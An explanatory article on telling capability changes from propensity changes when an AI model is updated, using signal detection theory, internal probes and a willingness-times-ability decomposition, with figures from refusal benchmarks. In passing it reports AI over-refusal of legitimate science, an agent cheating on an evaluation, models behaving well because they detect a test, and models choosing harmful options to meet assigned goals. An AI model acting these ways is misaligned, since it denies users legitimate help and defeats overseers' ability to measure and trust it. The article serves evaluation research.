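# Separating capability gains from propensity shifts when an AI model is updated

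## What are capabilities and propensities, and why does an update mix them up?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on an AI model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the model, first to predict text and then, using feedback, to give the kinds of answer they want. Every few months, the developer updates the model by replacing it with a new version whose weights or training have changed.

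After an update, users and regulators want to know whether the model behaves better. They mostly rely on scores, such as how often the model refuses a request or produces something harmful. Two very different updates can result in the same score.

Suppose a test has 200 requests, half of them harmful and half that only sound alarming, like a question about how to kill a stalled computer program. The old version of the model refuses 65% of the requests, and each of two possible successors refuses 48%.

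| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 65% |
| Successor A | 90 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 48% |
| Successor B | 76 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 48% |

The same drop in refusals, from 65% to 48%, could come from either of two changes to a model. Successor A has become better at recognising harmless requests. Successor B tells harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as the old version did, but it needs more evidence of harm before it declines, so it complies more readily with both kinds. Psychologists would say that A has gained sensitivity and that B has raised its criterion.

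A and B differ in two error rates. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. Harmful compliance means giving usable help with a request that the model should decline. A model that agrees to write a computer virus but produces code that does not run has given no usable help. To measure both errors, testers need both harmless prompts and prompts that the model should decline. For dangerous biology, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, assembled 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. They treat blocking benign science and releasing dangerous detail as separate failures, each with its own rate.

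Real training has produced something like successor B. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trained a model on material that favoured validating people, then had it judge posters who were at fault and posters who were not. The trained model endorsed more of the at-fault posters and also more of the blameless ones, up from 61% to between 67% and 78% for the blameless group. It still told the two groups apart as well as before.

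### Demands and incentives

A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. More precisely, a model has a capability when it would usually succeed at the task if it tried (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026, *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*). A model may therefore be able to guide someone towards a biological weapon but have no tendency to do so.

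A tester needs something more precise than that. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions, meaning properties that concern what a thing would do under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. Their standard example is a wine glass, which is fragile even while it stands untouched on the shelf, because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. We can't see fragility, but we can measure it by striking glasses with varying force and recording when they break.

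Some features of an AI model's situation make a task harder, and Voudouris and colleagues call these demands. Other features, called incentives, make a behaviour more or less attractive. A capability shows in how the model's behaviour changes with the demands, and a propensity shows in how it changes with the incentives.

A request for help with a cyberattack can make different demands on a model. The attack may need one step or a long chain of them, and it may exploit a well-known flaw or a new one. By raising these demands, a tester finds the point at which the model's attempts stop working. The same request may also come with or without a moral justification, from a user who seems malicious or vulnerable, and with or without hints that someone is monitoring the exchange. These details may well change whether the model tries, even though they don't change how hard the attack is to write.

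Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions and write both as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. The tester holds the system fixed, varies π, and measures how the probability changes. The resulting curve describes a capability if the tester varies the situation's demands, and a propensity if the tester varies its incentives.

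This notation makes the difficulty with updates easy to state. An update changes θ, and with it possibly every curve at once. A score on a fixed test is an average over whatever mixture of demands and incentives the test's authors happened to include. When the average moves, nobody can read off from it which curve moved. Voudouris and colleagues have an unkind comparison for such averages. Someone without a thermometer dips eight makeshift indicators into a cup of tea, a piece of chocolate and a hand among them, finds that five respond, and announces that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. (They extend the complaint to statistical models that infer a question's difficulty only from how many systems fail it.)

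Voudouris and colleagues hold that capabilities and propensities are conceptually independent kinds of disposition, and there is some evidence that models can differ in one without differing much in the other. *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from simulated crimes in which Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out their steps about equally well, avoiding failure 85.2% and 84.2% of the time. Yet Haiku used more force or destruction than the task required in 18.3% of runs, compared with 5.0% for Sonnet.

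A single feature of a situation can be both a demand and an incentive. Adding a plausible research story to a malicious request makes the harm harder to spot, which is a demand, and also supplies an excuse for helping, which is an incentive. Voudouris and colleagues concede that there is no mature theory yet of which features matter for which behaviour, and that demands and incentives may not be the only way to classify them. Testers can best use the distinction by deciding beforehand what each feature is supposed to change and then checking whether it does.

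They also warn that testers need to be clear about what they are testing. A fragile glass in a protective box survives a knock but is still just as fragile. Similarly, a deployed chatbot wraps the model in content filters and a standing instruction from the developer, and a change to either can look from outside like a change in the model.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) runs into this problem. It posed each protein-design task in three versions, aimed at a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, or one from a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of the harmless version rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Both models refused the most dangerous version 100% of the time, so most of the extra caution fell on legitimate work. The rise may come from a change in a filter around the model rather than from a greater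 readiness to refuse in the model itself. Of all refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter working from a few templates.

### How a capability gain moves a behavioural score

Confounding occurs when two causes change together and both affect the outcome being measured. Suppose a driver trades an old van for a sports car and gets more speeding fines the next year. The driver may have become reckless, or the van may have been unable to go that fast. We can't tell which from the fines alone, because we have no record of the driver using the sports car with the old habits.

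When a developer updates a model, it trains new capabilities and new propensities into one set of weights and releases them together. Even if the propensities did not change, the new capabilities could change a behavioural score in four ways.

A model can refuse fewer harmless questions, as successor A does, because it reads the context of a request more accurately, without being any less cautious.

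Better execution has the opposite effect, at least on safety scores. If a model attempts 20 of every 100 harmful requests and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, it produces two harmful results. If an update raises its success rate to half, it produces ten, even though it is no more willing to attempt harmful requests.

More knowledge raises any score that counts true statements, so a rise in truthfulness may mean only that the model knows more. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Evaluated Properties* gives this as its example of confounding, because truthfulness requires both accurate information and honest reporting.

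The last route is that a more capable model may notice that someone is evaluating it and behave well for that reason. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes models that suspect a test of their skill from models that suspect a test of their refusals.

It is often impossible to tell from the results alone which route was at work, or whether the propensity changed. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors and gave harmful answers more often. This might reflect greater willingness, or greater skill when the models did not refuse. The prompt set contained no harmless requests, so it can't be used to check whether judgement improved. Ford and colleagues point out that the lowest rating on the harm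 scale covered both refusals and harmless answers.

Capability affects some propensity tests more than others. Among the most affected are tests of truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, where the score behaves roughly like the product of what the model can do and what it is inclined to do. If the model grows more capable while its inclinations stay fixed, its truthfulness score rises because it knows more, and its helpfulness score rises because its help is better. Its harmlessness score could rise or fall, because any harm it does becomes more effective, but it may also get better at hiding harm from graders. A developer could therefore report steady progress on truthfulness and helpfulness over several versions without having changed the model's inclinations.

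At the other end are tests in which ability hardly affects the outcome. Tests of honesty in the strict sense belong here, because they measure whether a model reports what it believes, however little that may be. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of a coding model, tests for this by looking for outputs that contradict what the model knows. Making a test's questions easy also reduces the role of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing tests for mixing propensity with capability whenever the situations vary in difficulty. It uses questions simple enough that a wrong answer would mostly reflect a bias. However, easy questions reveal less about how the model behaves when the work is hard.

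A study of agents that operate smartphones shows how large the difference between the two ends can be. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 moments when the next tap decides whether something goes wrong, such as when a payment page appears although the user only asked to download a song. They classified each model's next action as safe, unsafe, or neither. Across eight models, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action, safe or unsafe, but at only 0.239 with choosing the safe action once the model did something relevant. A score based on how often models take relevant actions would therefore be close to a capability score. The rate of safe choices among those actions seems to depend far less on capability, although eight models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation in either direction.

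### The reverse error

A change in propensity can also be mistaken for a change in capability, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which three of six leading models refused every task in a test of protein-design software. Their scores of zero don't show whether they could use the software. If a new version of a model starts refusing such tasks, its measured capability will drop sharply even if its ability has not changed.

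Cheating has a similar effect. CeSIA mentions an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model that cheated on a research task set by the evaluation organisation METR. The run therefore didn't show whether the agent could have done the work properly.

A model's habits can affect even a measure designed to capture inability. In the phone study, Tang and colleagues reran some cases with an instruction that let the agent act without asking again whenever the user had already given permission. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of useless actions rose from 30.0% to 46.5%, although its weights were the same in both runs.

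### Why it matters which one changed

Capability problems and propensity problems need different remedies. In the phone study, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the unsafe action 10.4% of the time, and AutoGLM 9B, a much weaker model, did so 9.5% of the time. But Gemini took the safe action in 62.0% of cases and AutoGLM in only 19.0%. In most of the remaining cases, AutoGLM did nothing relevant. When Gemini did something relevant, it chose the safe action about six times in seven. AutoGLM first needs to get better at operating the phone, and its harm rate may rise as it improves. Three other models followed harmful instructions in more than two thirds of cases, and making them better at using the screen would not fix that.

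Failures of choice can themselves have different causes. *ManagerBench* (2025) asked models which of two options was more harmful and got ratings close to those of humans, yet many of the same models picked harmful options when these served their assigned goal. More training in recognising harm would do little for these models because they already recognise it. It could be the right treatment for a model like the old version in the table, which refuses 40 harmless requests in 100.

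Forecasts for the next version differ too. CeSIA separates a model that cannot yet carry out an attack from one that tries and fails. The first model's good result will last only until it becomes capable enough, so it makes sense to ask how much more capability the attack would take. If harmful output rose after an update because execution improved, the next gain in capability will probably raise it again, even if the developer leaves the model's propensities unchanged. If it rose because the model became more willing, the developer may be able to undo the change in the next round of training, and the trend in capability would be the wrong basis for a forecast.

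## When a new version refuses less, is it judging requests better?

It may be. To find out, a tester has to measure refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately, then combine them using signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s. Suppose two radar operators are watching noisy screens for aircraft. One raises the alarm at every flicker, so she misses almost no aircraft but raises many false alarms. The other waits for a bright, steady blip, so he raises few false alarms but misses some aircraft. Despite their different records, they may be equally good at telling aircraft from noise.

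### Two rates and two numbers

A model that has to decide whether to refuse is in much the same position. Harmful requests take the place of the aircraft, and refusal takes the place of the alarm. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which is its rate of over-refusal. (The harmful requests that it does not refuse are misses. They set an upper limit on harmful compliance, because some of the answers will be useless.)

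The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. Harmless requests mostly give little and harmful ones mostly give a lot, with the amounts in each group following a bell curve. The two curves overlap because some harmless requests look a lot like harmful ones. For example, a shopkeeper and a shoplifter might ask similar questions about common shoplifting methods. The model refuses whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

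Research on real models gives some support to this picture. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) plotted models' internal representations of prompts and found that the harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals often lay near the boundary between the safe and unsafe regions.

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A negative c means the model refuses on fairly weak evidence, and a positive c means it needs stronger evidence to refuse.

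Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to work out both numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position along a bell curve. About 84% of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. Similarly, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same pair of quantities to other decisions, to study when models act and when they hold back.

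### A worked example

Suppose an old version of a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Two candidate replacements each refuse only 5% of harmless requests. They would look equally successful in a report that gave only the over-refusal rate.

| | Harmful refused (H) | Harmless refused (FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Sharper successor | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
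| Laxer successor | 68% | 5% | 2.11 | 0.59 |

For the old version, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The threshold therefore lies 0.84 above the centre of the harmless curve and 1.28 below the centre of the harmful one. Adding these distances gives a d′ of 2.12. The midpoint between the two centres is 1.06 above the harmless centre, and the threshold is 0.22 below that midpoint, so c is −0.22.

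The laxer successor is no better at judging requests, because the curves for harmless and harmful requests are as far apart as before. Only the threshold has moved, from 0.84 to 1.64 above the harmless centre. The model over-refuses less because it now needs more evidence of harm before it refuses any request, and so it also answers 32 in every 100 harmful requests, up from 10.

The sharper successor still refuses 90% of harmful requests, so the centre of its harmful curve is still 1.28 above the threshold. But the threshold is now 1.64 above the harmless centre. The two centres are therefore 2.93 apart, which means this model does tell harmful requests from harmless ones better.

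The value of c changes in the sharper successor too, from −0.22 to 0.18, even though the model refuses harmful requests at the same rate as before. This happens because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint has shifted. If we hold the threshold and the harmful curve still, the harmless curve has moved away by 0.80. The midpoint has therefore moved 0.40 in the same direction, which leaves the threshold 0.40 further above it. Whenever the hit rate stays fixed, c rises by half of any gain in d′. A rise in c therefore doesn't prove on its own that a model has become more willing to help with harmful requests, and it has to be read together with d′ and the hit rate.

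A developer can use a gain in sensitivity to refuse more harmful requests, fewer harmless ones, or both. With a d′ of 2.93 and the old c of −0.22, the sharper successor would have refused 95% of harmful requests and 11% of harmless ones. Instead, the whole gain went to reducing over-refusal. Which is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, which signal detection theory does not specify.

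Subtracting FA from H is simpler, but the result can mislead. The gap between them is 70 points for the old version and 63 for the laxer successor, as if the update had damaged the model's judgement. For successor B in the previous section's table, which also changed little except its threshold, the gap grew from 50 points to 56. A given shift of the threshold catches fewer cases near the tail of a bell curve than near the middle, so it can widen or narrow the gap even when sensitivity stays the same. The z function corrects for this if the curves have the shape the theory assumes.

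### Perfect scores and unequal curves

The formulas fail when a model refuses all or none of the requests of one kind, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, so a model that refuses h of n harmful requests has a corrected hit rate of (h + 0.5)/(n + 1). The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses it to score models' predictions of their own refusals.

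The correction limits how high d′ can go, and the limit depends on the number of requests in the test. A model that makes no mistakes gets a d′ of about 3.6 on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, and about 6.0 on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. A comparison of two versions must therefore use the same number of requests for both, and preferably the same requests.

The test also needs hard requests, because an update has almost no room to show a gain if the old version rarely errs. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found the classic over-refusal test sets close to saturated in current models, even with blocks by the providers' filters logged separately.

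A more awkward problem is that the formulas assume equal spreads. Harmful requests may well vary more than harmless ones, since some are blatant and others are subtle. For example, the harmful curve might be one and a half times as wide as the harmless one, with its centre 2.5 harmless standard deviations higher. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the model would then refuse 87% of harmful requests, and the formula would give a d′ of 1.95. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 5% would lower the hit rate to 72% but increase the calculated d′ to 2.21, even though the model has only become laxer.

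A tester could guard against this by measuring each version at several thresholds, using instructions that make it more or less cautious, and plotting its hit rate against its false-alarm rate. If the new version's points fall on the old version's curve, the update has changed the criterion. If they lie above it, the new version catches more harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate. This comparison needs more runs than a single score, but it doesn't depend on the spreads being equal.

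### How refusals of harmful and harmless requests went together

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) published the largest early collection of paired rates in *OR-Bench*. They had a model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and used other models to filter out any that remained harmful. The result was 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000. They added 600 toxic prompts so that a model could not do well by answering everything.

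They tested 32 models, among them several generations of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama from 2023 and 2024. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. We'd expect this if the models differed mainly in their criteria. If they had differed mainly in sensitivity, the better models would have refused more toxic prompts and fewer harmless ones, and the correlation would have been negative.

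Cui and colleagues also tested three successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The values of d′ and c below come from applying the formulas to their refusal rates.

| Version | Toxic refused | Hard harmless refused | d′ and c, hard set | All harmless refused | d′ and c, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 94.7% | 57.4% | 1.43, −0.90 | 34.7% | 2.01, −0.61 |
| June 2023 | 92.1% | 38.4% | 1.71, −0.56 | 2.4% | 3.39, 0.28 |
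| January 2024 | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.45, 0.42 | 0.9% | 2.67, 1.03 |

Over-refusal fell with both updates, but only the June 2023 update made the model better at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones. That improvement holds whichever set of harmless prompts we use, and the model lost little of its caution towards toxic prompts. In January 2024, sensitivity fell again and the criterion rose sharply. The model answered 37.9% of toxic prompts, up from 7.9%.

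Between the first version (March 2023) and the last (January 2024), d′ barely moved on the hard set, so the whole change there looks like a shift of criterion. But on the full set, d′ rose from 2.01 to 2.67.

Both sets have flaws as tests of judgment. Cui and colleagues built the hard set from prompts that at least three large or recent models had refused, and the January 2024 version was one of those models. The set is therefore probably harder for that version than for its predecessors. The full set avoids this bias, but Pan and colleagues found that many of its prompts lie close to plainly benign ones in the models' internal representations, which makes them easy. Cui and colleagues also counted refusals on the full set by searching for stock phrases, a method that misses some. Because the threshold shifted so much, unequal spreads could also account for part of the apparent gain. It seems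 safe to say that the January version had become much readier to comply, but the evidence that it judged requests better than the March version did is much weaker.

The change from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more encouraging. Refusals of hard harmless prompts fell from 94.4% to 43.8%, while refusals of toxic prompts fell only from 99.7% to 97.0%. By the formulas, d′ rose from 1.16 to 2.04. The size of the gain is uncertain because Claude 3 Opus was among the models whose refusals defined the hard set, and Claude 3 Sonnet probably tended to refuse the same prompts as Opus. Gemini moved in the opposite direction to GPT-3.5, with 1.5 Pro refusing far more of both toxic and harmless prompts than 1.0 Pro.

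### What a system prompt changes

Many things change at once between commercial versions of a model. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) instead holds the models and requests fixed and varies only the system prompt, the instruction a developer places before the user's messages.

They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority. An Answer prompt told the model to answer directly when possible, a Refuse prompt told it to refuse requests that might enable harm, and a Clarify prompt told it to ask when the user's intent was unclear. The other families included one that told the model to rely on evidence and one that told it to offer safe alternatives. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one gave conditions for applying it, and the clearest also said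 what to do in uncertain cases. They wrote three wordings for each family at each level, making 72 prompts in total.

The study covered 13 models. It tested ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous along with harmful counterparts. Another model classified each response without seeing the request or the system prompt.

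The choice of model affected sensitivity (d′) far more than the prompts did. Gupta and Tanwisuth report partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. For d′, it was 0.914 for the model, 0.080 for the prompt family and 0.014 for clarity, and the effect of clarity was too small to distinguish from chance. The model also had the largest effect on c, at 0.942, but the prompts mattered more than they did for d′, at 0.286 for the family and 0.188 for clarity.

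Average c was 0.302 under Refuse prompts and 0.553 under Answer prompts, and it was higher under Answer prompts for all 13 models. At these values, a model with a d′ of 2.36, close to the average, would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones under Refuse prompts, and 73% and 4% under Answer prompts. Clearer, more detailed instructions lowered average c from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while average d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. They thus made the models more likely to refuse without reliably improving their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

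Prompts did affect sensitivity a little. It averaged 2.46 under Answer prompts and 2.25 under Evidence prompts, though the direction of such differences varied by model. The effect of prompts also varied by model in an earlier experiment by Cui and colleagues, who told four models to be both helpful and safe. All four then refused more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. The increases were around 35% for toxic prompts and 55% for harmless ones in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and around 20% and 10% in Mistral Large. If these are percentage points, GPT-3.5's sensitivity stayed at about 1.4 and Mistral's rose from 1.9 to about 2.3.

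These results help explain why refusals changed after an update. If a developer changes the weights and the system prompt in the same release, and refusals shift while d′ stays the same, the prompt alone could be responsible. A large change in d′ suggests that the weights are responsible. The tester can check by running both versions with the same system prompt, and ideally with none.

Further training can change sensitivity. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill-Llama-70B by training Llama 3.3 70B further on examples of step-by-step reasoning. On the same 850 requests, Gupta and Tanwisuth measured a d′ of 2.29 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.98 for the DeepSeek model. The additional training seems to have more than halved the model's ability to separate harmful from harmless requests in its refusals. Judged by refusal rates alone, this loss might have looked like a more permissive policy.

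The figures for the most capable models are much weaker evidence. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their estimates of d′ were 3.14, 2.88 and 4.08, but the set of requests that all 13 models shared contained only 8 harmful ones. With one answer per request, refusing all eight instead of seven raises d′ by about 0.6. The ranking of these three models could easily change with another set of requests.

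The value of d′ also depends on how hard the requests are. Replacing subtle harmful requests with blatant ones would raise every model's d′, even if the models stayed the same. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared only the 28 shared requests, their estimates of d′ changed, though prompts still affected c more than d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth also assumed equal spreads, and drew each model's curve from its average d′ instead of tracing it through many thresholds. Their values therefore describe these models on these requests, and a d′ of 3 in one study and 2.5 in another doesn't establish a decline.

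The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only explicit refusals, so a response that declined the harmful part and offered a safe alternative counted as a miss, just like full compliance. An update that taught a model to give such responses instead of flat refusals would lower its hit rate and raise its c, even if the model gave no more harmful help. These responses are also hard to label reliably. A human rater who checked 105 responses from the three frontier models agreed with the automatic labels on only 72, and most of the disagreements involved safe alternatives.

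### Recognising harm and refusing

These studies measure sensitivity from a model's refusals, so a low value may mean that the model fails to recognise harm, or that it recognises harm but acts on it inconsistently. For example, if a model refuses harmful requests reliably in English but not in Hindi, its overall d′ will be lower even if it understands both languages perfectly. To distinguish these cases, researchers have examined the models' internals.

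As a model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. The difference is a harmfulness direction, a pattern of activation that grows stronger as requests become more harmful. The same method applied to refused and accepted requests gives a refusal direction. If the model used the same internal representation for recognising harm and for refusing, the two directions should be nearly the same.

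*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. When a model accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones, its activations at the last token of the user's request grouped these requests by how harmful they actually were. The grouping instead followed whether the model would refuse at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. A model can thus refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless, or accept one that it represents as harmful.

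Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

They also tested whether the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model has to answer affirmatively to call a request harmful, so a general tendency to refuse can't produce that answer. Strengthening the harmfulness direction on harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

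One result from Zhao and colleagues is close to a before-and-after comparison. They examined models that further training had made willing to accept harmful instructions, and found that the training had barely altered the models' internal representation of harmfulness. The models still recognised harm much as before, even though their behaviour had changed a great deal.

Later work supports the separation in newer models but adds complications. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied four open-weight models from different developers. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction, which was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine 0.16).

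This 5.01 is also a d′, but it measures the separation of activations, not refusals. A threshold halfway between the two groups would misclassify fewer than 1% of the requests. The gap between 5.01 and the values of roughly 1 to 4 that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured for refusals doesn't show that models recognise far more harm than they act on, because the requests were different and the activations were measured along a direction chosen because it separates harmful from harmless. The comparison would need activations and refusals measured on the same requests.

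Refusal also seems to draw on different information in different models. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's internal state between matched requests and measured the effect on its signals for refusal and moral judgement. Refusal responded to a narrow signal of harm, while judgement drew on a much wider range of moral content. In Llama 3.1, refusal drew on this wider content as well. The OLMo-3 result rests on 42 pairs, too few to firmly establish the difference between refusal and judgement, and the evidence for GPT-OSS is only correlational.

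Zhao and colleagues' test of judgement only partly held up. When Reblitz-Richardson strengthened the harmfulness direction in Qwen2.5-14B, 33% of replies flipped. In Llama 3.1 8B, 23% flipped at first, but none did under a stricter version of the test.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied weights instead of activations. They distinguished four abilities: generating harmful content, refusing to generate it, detecting that a request is harmful, and explaining why it is. They located the weights most important for each and found that the four sets hardly overlapped. Disabling the weights for generating harmful content, about a thousandth of a percent of the model, sharply reduced harmful output, but the model could still detect and explain harm. Damaging either generation or refusal left the other intact.

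Orgad and colleagues point out that this shows only that the weights are necessary. The small set can't generate anything without the rest of the model. The separation was also imperfect, since the altered models refused harmless requests for financial advice more often. Still, finding that either ability can fail without the other is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a small cosine is.

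For example, Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, compared the model's harmfulness directions in six languages. The English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had a similarity of about 0.95 with each other. The model therefore represents harm in nearly the same way in all six languages, so most of the unevenness must arise later, between recognition and response.

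Recognition still differed somewhat, as a simple classifier that read the activations was about seven percentage points more accurate in English. Recognition also influences refusal, even though their directions differ. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harmfulness signal throughout the response, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones.

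### What probes could add to a before-and-after comparison

A probe is a measurement that reads some property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. Suppose an updated model refuses 68% of harmful requests where the old version refused 90%. The developer could give both versions the same requests and use a probe to measure how well each version's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If the separation is unchanged, the update probably changed what the model does after it detects harm. If the separation has shrunk, the new version may no longer detect some of the harm, and restoring the old refusal threshold would not fully solve the problem.

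Probes could also explain why a new version separates harmful from harmless requests better. It might have learned to recognise harm that the old version missed. Or the old version might have represented the harmless requests correctly but refused them anyway, and the update trained the model to act on those representations. Either change would raise the d′ of its refusals by the same amount, but the developer would want to know which had happened before planning the next round of training.

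Plotting how often each version refuses against the strength of its internal harm signal might show the threshold more directly. If the update only moved the threshold, the curve should shift sideways and keep its shape. A flatter curve would mean that refusals followed the harm signal less closely than before. None of the studies above has done this for two successive commercial versions.

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, for example by strengthening a signal and observing the response. So far, these interventions have involved small samples and mostly small open-weight models. A probe may also have learned to detect something other than harm. If the harmful examples mention weapons more often than the harmless ones do, a probe can separate them by topic and still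 appear to detect harm very well.

An update can also change the internal representation itself. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3 through its training and found that one stage of fine-tuning rotated its representation of moral content by about 40 degrees. A probe fitted to the old version might therefore work poorly on the new one, even if the new version recognises harm just as well. The developer has to fit a separate probe to each version and test both probes on requests that weren't used to fit either one.

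An update can also change the relation between recognizing harm and refusing. Orgad and colleagues found that safety training makes the weights for harmful generation easier to separate from the model's other weights, and *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions. After an update that used such a method, a stronger link between recognition and refusal would be intended, and a probe based on the old relation would give misleading results.

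Outside testers usually can't run probes on commercial models, because they have no access to the activations. They can ask the model in a separate conversation whether a request could cause harm and compare the answer with its refusals, much as *ManagerBench* compared models' ratings of harm with their choices. But training also shapes these answers, and an update may change a model's answers about harm without changing how well it recognises harm.

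## When a new version does more harm, is it more willing or more able?

A model does harm on request only if it attempts what the user asks and the attempt works. Its willingness is the chance that it attempts a harmful request, and its ability is the chance that it succeeds if it does. Multiplying the two gives the rate of harmful success:

rate of harmful success = willingness × ability

Suppose the old version of a model attempts 30% of harmful requests and succeeds in 40% of those attempts, so it produces 12 harmful results per 100 requests. The new version attempts 20% and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, so it produces 18. The new version does more harm because it is more able, even though it is less willing.

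### Dividing the change between willingness and ability

Demographers have a method for working out how much each factor contributed to a change like this. One country may have a higher death rate than another because people of any given age are likelier to die there, or only because it has more old people. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa found a way to split such a difference into a part for each cause. Her method treats the two populations symmetrically, as *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) recounts. Applied to two versions of a model, it multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other:

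part due to willingness = change in willingness × average ability = −0.10 × 0.65 = −0.065

part due to ability = change in ability × average willingness = 0.50 × 0.25 = +0.125

The lower willingness removed 6.5 harmful results per 100 requests and the greater ability added 12.5, which together make the rise of 6.

Using averages avoids an arbitrary choice of one version as the reference. If we weighted the change in willingness by the old version's ability, the parts would be −0.04 for willingness and +0.10 for ability. With the new version's ability, they would be −0.09 and +0.15. Both pairs add up to 0.06, and neither is more correct. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes the same dependence on the reference group in two-part splits like this one. Kitagawa's parts lie halfway between the two pairs. They divide up a change that has already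 happened, so they don't predict what either change would have done alone. For example, greater ability alone would have raised the harmful results from 12 to 27.

Published test results allow the same calculation for real models. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 plainly malicious tasks for agents, which are models that use tools such as web search and email to carry out a task in several steps. The tasks cover eleven kinds of harm, including fraud and harassment, and variants of each task bring the total to 440. The tools are imitations, so the agents do no real harm. A checklist for each task records how much of it the agent completed, and the harm score is the average over all tasks.

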